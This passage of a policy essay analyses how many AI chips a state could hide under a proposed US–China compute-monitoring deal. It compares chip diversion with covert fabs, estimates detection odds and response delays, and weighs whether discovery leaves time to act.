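The most detailed estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) describes a deal in which the United States and China monitor each other's AI chips. The project presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. The range mentioned earlier, 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power, comes from a reader's quotation of the project's supplement on covert projects. It is an 80% interval for what a competent Chinese effort could divert if it began a year before the deal and gave the United States no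 unambiguous evidence. The reader reports a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for later detection.

In the scenario's main branch, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the roughly 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. If the percentages apply to the same 200 million, the interval runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million, with a median of 1.5 million (0.75%). The main branch is below that median, so it is a fairly mild case for the defenders of the deal.

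Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed some of the scenario's text, says the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, partly through chip companies' customer records, leaving 1.5% hidden. That hidden share is just above the top of the quoted interval, so it seems more like a pessimistic case than a best guess.

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's ownership records to estimate a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. Epoch AI could not trace 4.5 million frontier AI chips to an owning company, and 1.12 million of these are attributable to China. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which they take as the limit.

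| Source of hidden chips | H100-equivalents | Kind of supply |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion before a US–China deal (AI Futures Project, as quoted) | 200,000–2.8 million | Existing chips, once |
| Untraced chips (Koopmanschap and Barten) | About 1 million chips | Existing chips, once |
| Small 7 nm fab | 115,000–461,000 a year | New chips, continuing |
| Small 28 nm fab | 35,000–130,000 a year | New chips, continuing |

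In a single year, a small hidden fab adds less computing power than a competent diversion might, but the fab keeps producing. One participant in the debate about the scenario thought that AI chips mostly break after about five years of use. On that assumption, diverted chips would be nearly gone after five years, while the small 7 nm fab would sustain a stock of about 1.4 million H100-equivalents for as long as it ran. A state planning for a short agreement would therefore do better to divert chips, but the fab becomes more attractive for a longer one.

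The scenario's defenders give new production little attention. Astral Codex Ten calls the supply of new chips easy to control, because only a few companies can design AI chips and only a few factories can make them, all in the United States, China or states that depend on them. Auditors would watch the shipments. This argument covers only known factories. Auditors would not know to visit a hidden fab, which would belong to one of the two parties the deal has to bind.

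Estimates of the chance of discovery are even less formal. One critic of the scenario thought it over 70% likely that espionage would uncover a covert project in a world where governments had already dismantled the chip supply chain and would presumably be looking hard. A member of the scenario's team thought that others would very likely detect a project of 500,000 H100-equivalents, but was less sure of this without future technology such as reliable lie detectors. Both estimates cover the whole project, including the people who train the models, and neither comes with a calculation. A 70% chance over five years corresponds to a detection rate of 0.24 a year, close to the 0.3 assumed for the data centre.

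### How much hidden computing is dangerous

Supporters and critics of such agreements roughly agree on how large a hidden project could plausibly be but disagree about what it could do. Astral Codex Ten reports the AI Futures Project's calculation that a state with 1.5% of computing power would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. The reasoning is that computing power drives AI progress, so a secret project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would advance slowly because it has 0.5% of the roughly 100 million used for lawful AI research.

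One objection is that algorithms spread more easily than computing power, so under a deal with open research, a hidden project would have the world's best methods without developing them itself. On the forum page where the AI Futures Project announced the scenario, a critic argued that researchers would probably discover a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that the plan does too little to prevent this. Others replied that the plan does try to slow such research, and that about 90% of progress in algorithms itself depends on large-scale computing. Nobody in the exchange offered evidence for the 90% figure. If it is right, the importance of a hidden fab depends mainly on how many chips it makes. If it is badly wrong, a few thousand chips could be enough to produce superhuman AI, and a state would not need a fab to get them.

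Another reader judged the danger by comparing the project's computing power with that of human brains. By one estimate, a human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, about as many as an H100. A project with 1.5 million H100-equivalents could then run at least 1.5 million simulated minds, if it knew how to build them. The comparison is weak evidence about timing, because it assumes that the project already has software as efficient as a brain. But it explains why people who expect such software soon find a ten-year safety margin hard to believe.

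The danger also depends on how much computing power the agreement leaves in legal use. A co-author of the scenario argued that a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little advantage in a world that keeps building monitored data centres, but might gain a real one in a world that had dismantled its chip industry. The figures for the small 7 nm fab are consistent with this, since its yearly output is 0.14% of 200 million H100-equivalents but would be nearly 30% of the total in a world limited to 1 million. Strict limits on chips therefore make each hidden fab more dangerous, but they should also make a fab easier to find, because equipment orders and skilled staff would stand out in a world that had stopped making AI chips.

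Falling compute requirements would make small hidden fabs matter more. If the computing needed for a given capability keeps shrinking threefold each year, the 320,000 H100-equivalents that reach the 10^27 cap today would shrink to about 1,300 after five years. A small 28 nm fab could make those in about ten days. Astral Codex Ten concludes that an agreement built on mutual verification becomes impossible once academic hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI. Until then, hidden fabs matter while a violation needs more chips than a state can easily hold back but fewer than a conspicuous factory would make. How long that period lasts depends mainly on the pace of algorithmic progress, which an agreement may slow.

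### Whether discovery leaves time to act

A fab keeps producing after it is located, while governments confirm what it is and agree on a response. At Kumchang-ri, nine months passed between the public accusation and the inspectors' visit. If the same delay applied, watchers would have to locate the small 7 nm fab before it opened to stop it short of 100,000 H100-equivalents. The chance of that is about 15%, and it is about the same for the small 28 nm fab. The large 7 nm fab reaches that total so quickly that they would have to locate it eight months before it opened, and the chance of that is about 30%.

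A faster procedure would have a limited effect. Even with no delay, the chance of catching a fab in time would be 18% for either small fab and 37% for the large one. Watchers miss the small fabs because they don't learn of them in time, and quicker diplomacy cannot fix that. Delay still matters once a fab is found, because nine months of full production adds 216,000 H100-equivalents at the small 7 nm fab and more than 2 million at the large one.

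Koopmanschap and Barten analyze detection and leave the response to others. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, argues that the plan fails at the response. The plan lets each side destroy the other's computing power if the deal breaks down, but the critic finds no agreed procedure for settling disputes before that point. He adds that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar clearly shows when missiles are in the air, whereas a dangerous advance in AI would give no comparable sign and the alarm would come from experts who disagree. A member of the team behind the plan replied that even a loosely structured deal would be better than none, and invited better designs.

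The critic's point about signals is less damaging for a hidden fab. Whether a training method is unsafe is a matter of judgement, but inspectors who enter a building can see whether it contains lithography machines, and whether its owner declared it is a matter of fact. The point about procedure applies in full. A state that expects the only possible response to be ruinous may reasonably doubt that anyone will use it over one small fab. If so, it will expect to lose little from being caught, and deterring it will require a higher probability of detection, possibly higher than any monitoring could achieve.

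Scher and colleagues warn that suspicion alone could cause an agreement to collapse if the major powers could not satisfy each other that nothing was hidden, so an agreement could fail even if no hidden fab existed. They want states to use their intelligence services and share information voluntarily before an agreement takes effect, so that each side starts with a shared estimate of where the other's chips are. Similar preparation would help with fabs. If both sides checked a list of chip factories, scanners and memory suppliers before signing, a later hidden fab would be easier to notice, and an innocent state would have evidence to cite if a rival's analysts mistook a battery plant for a fab.
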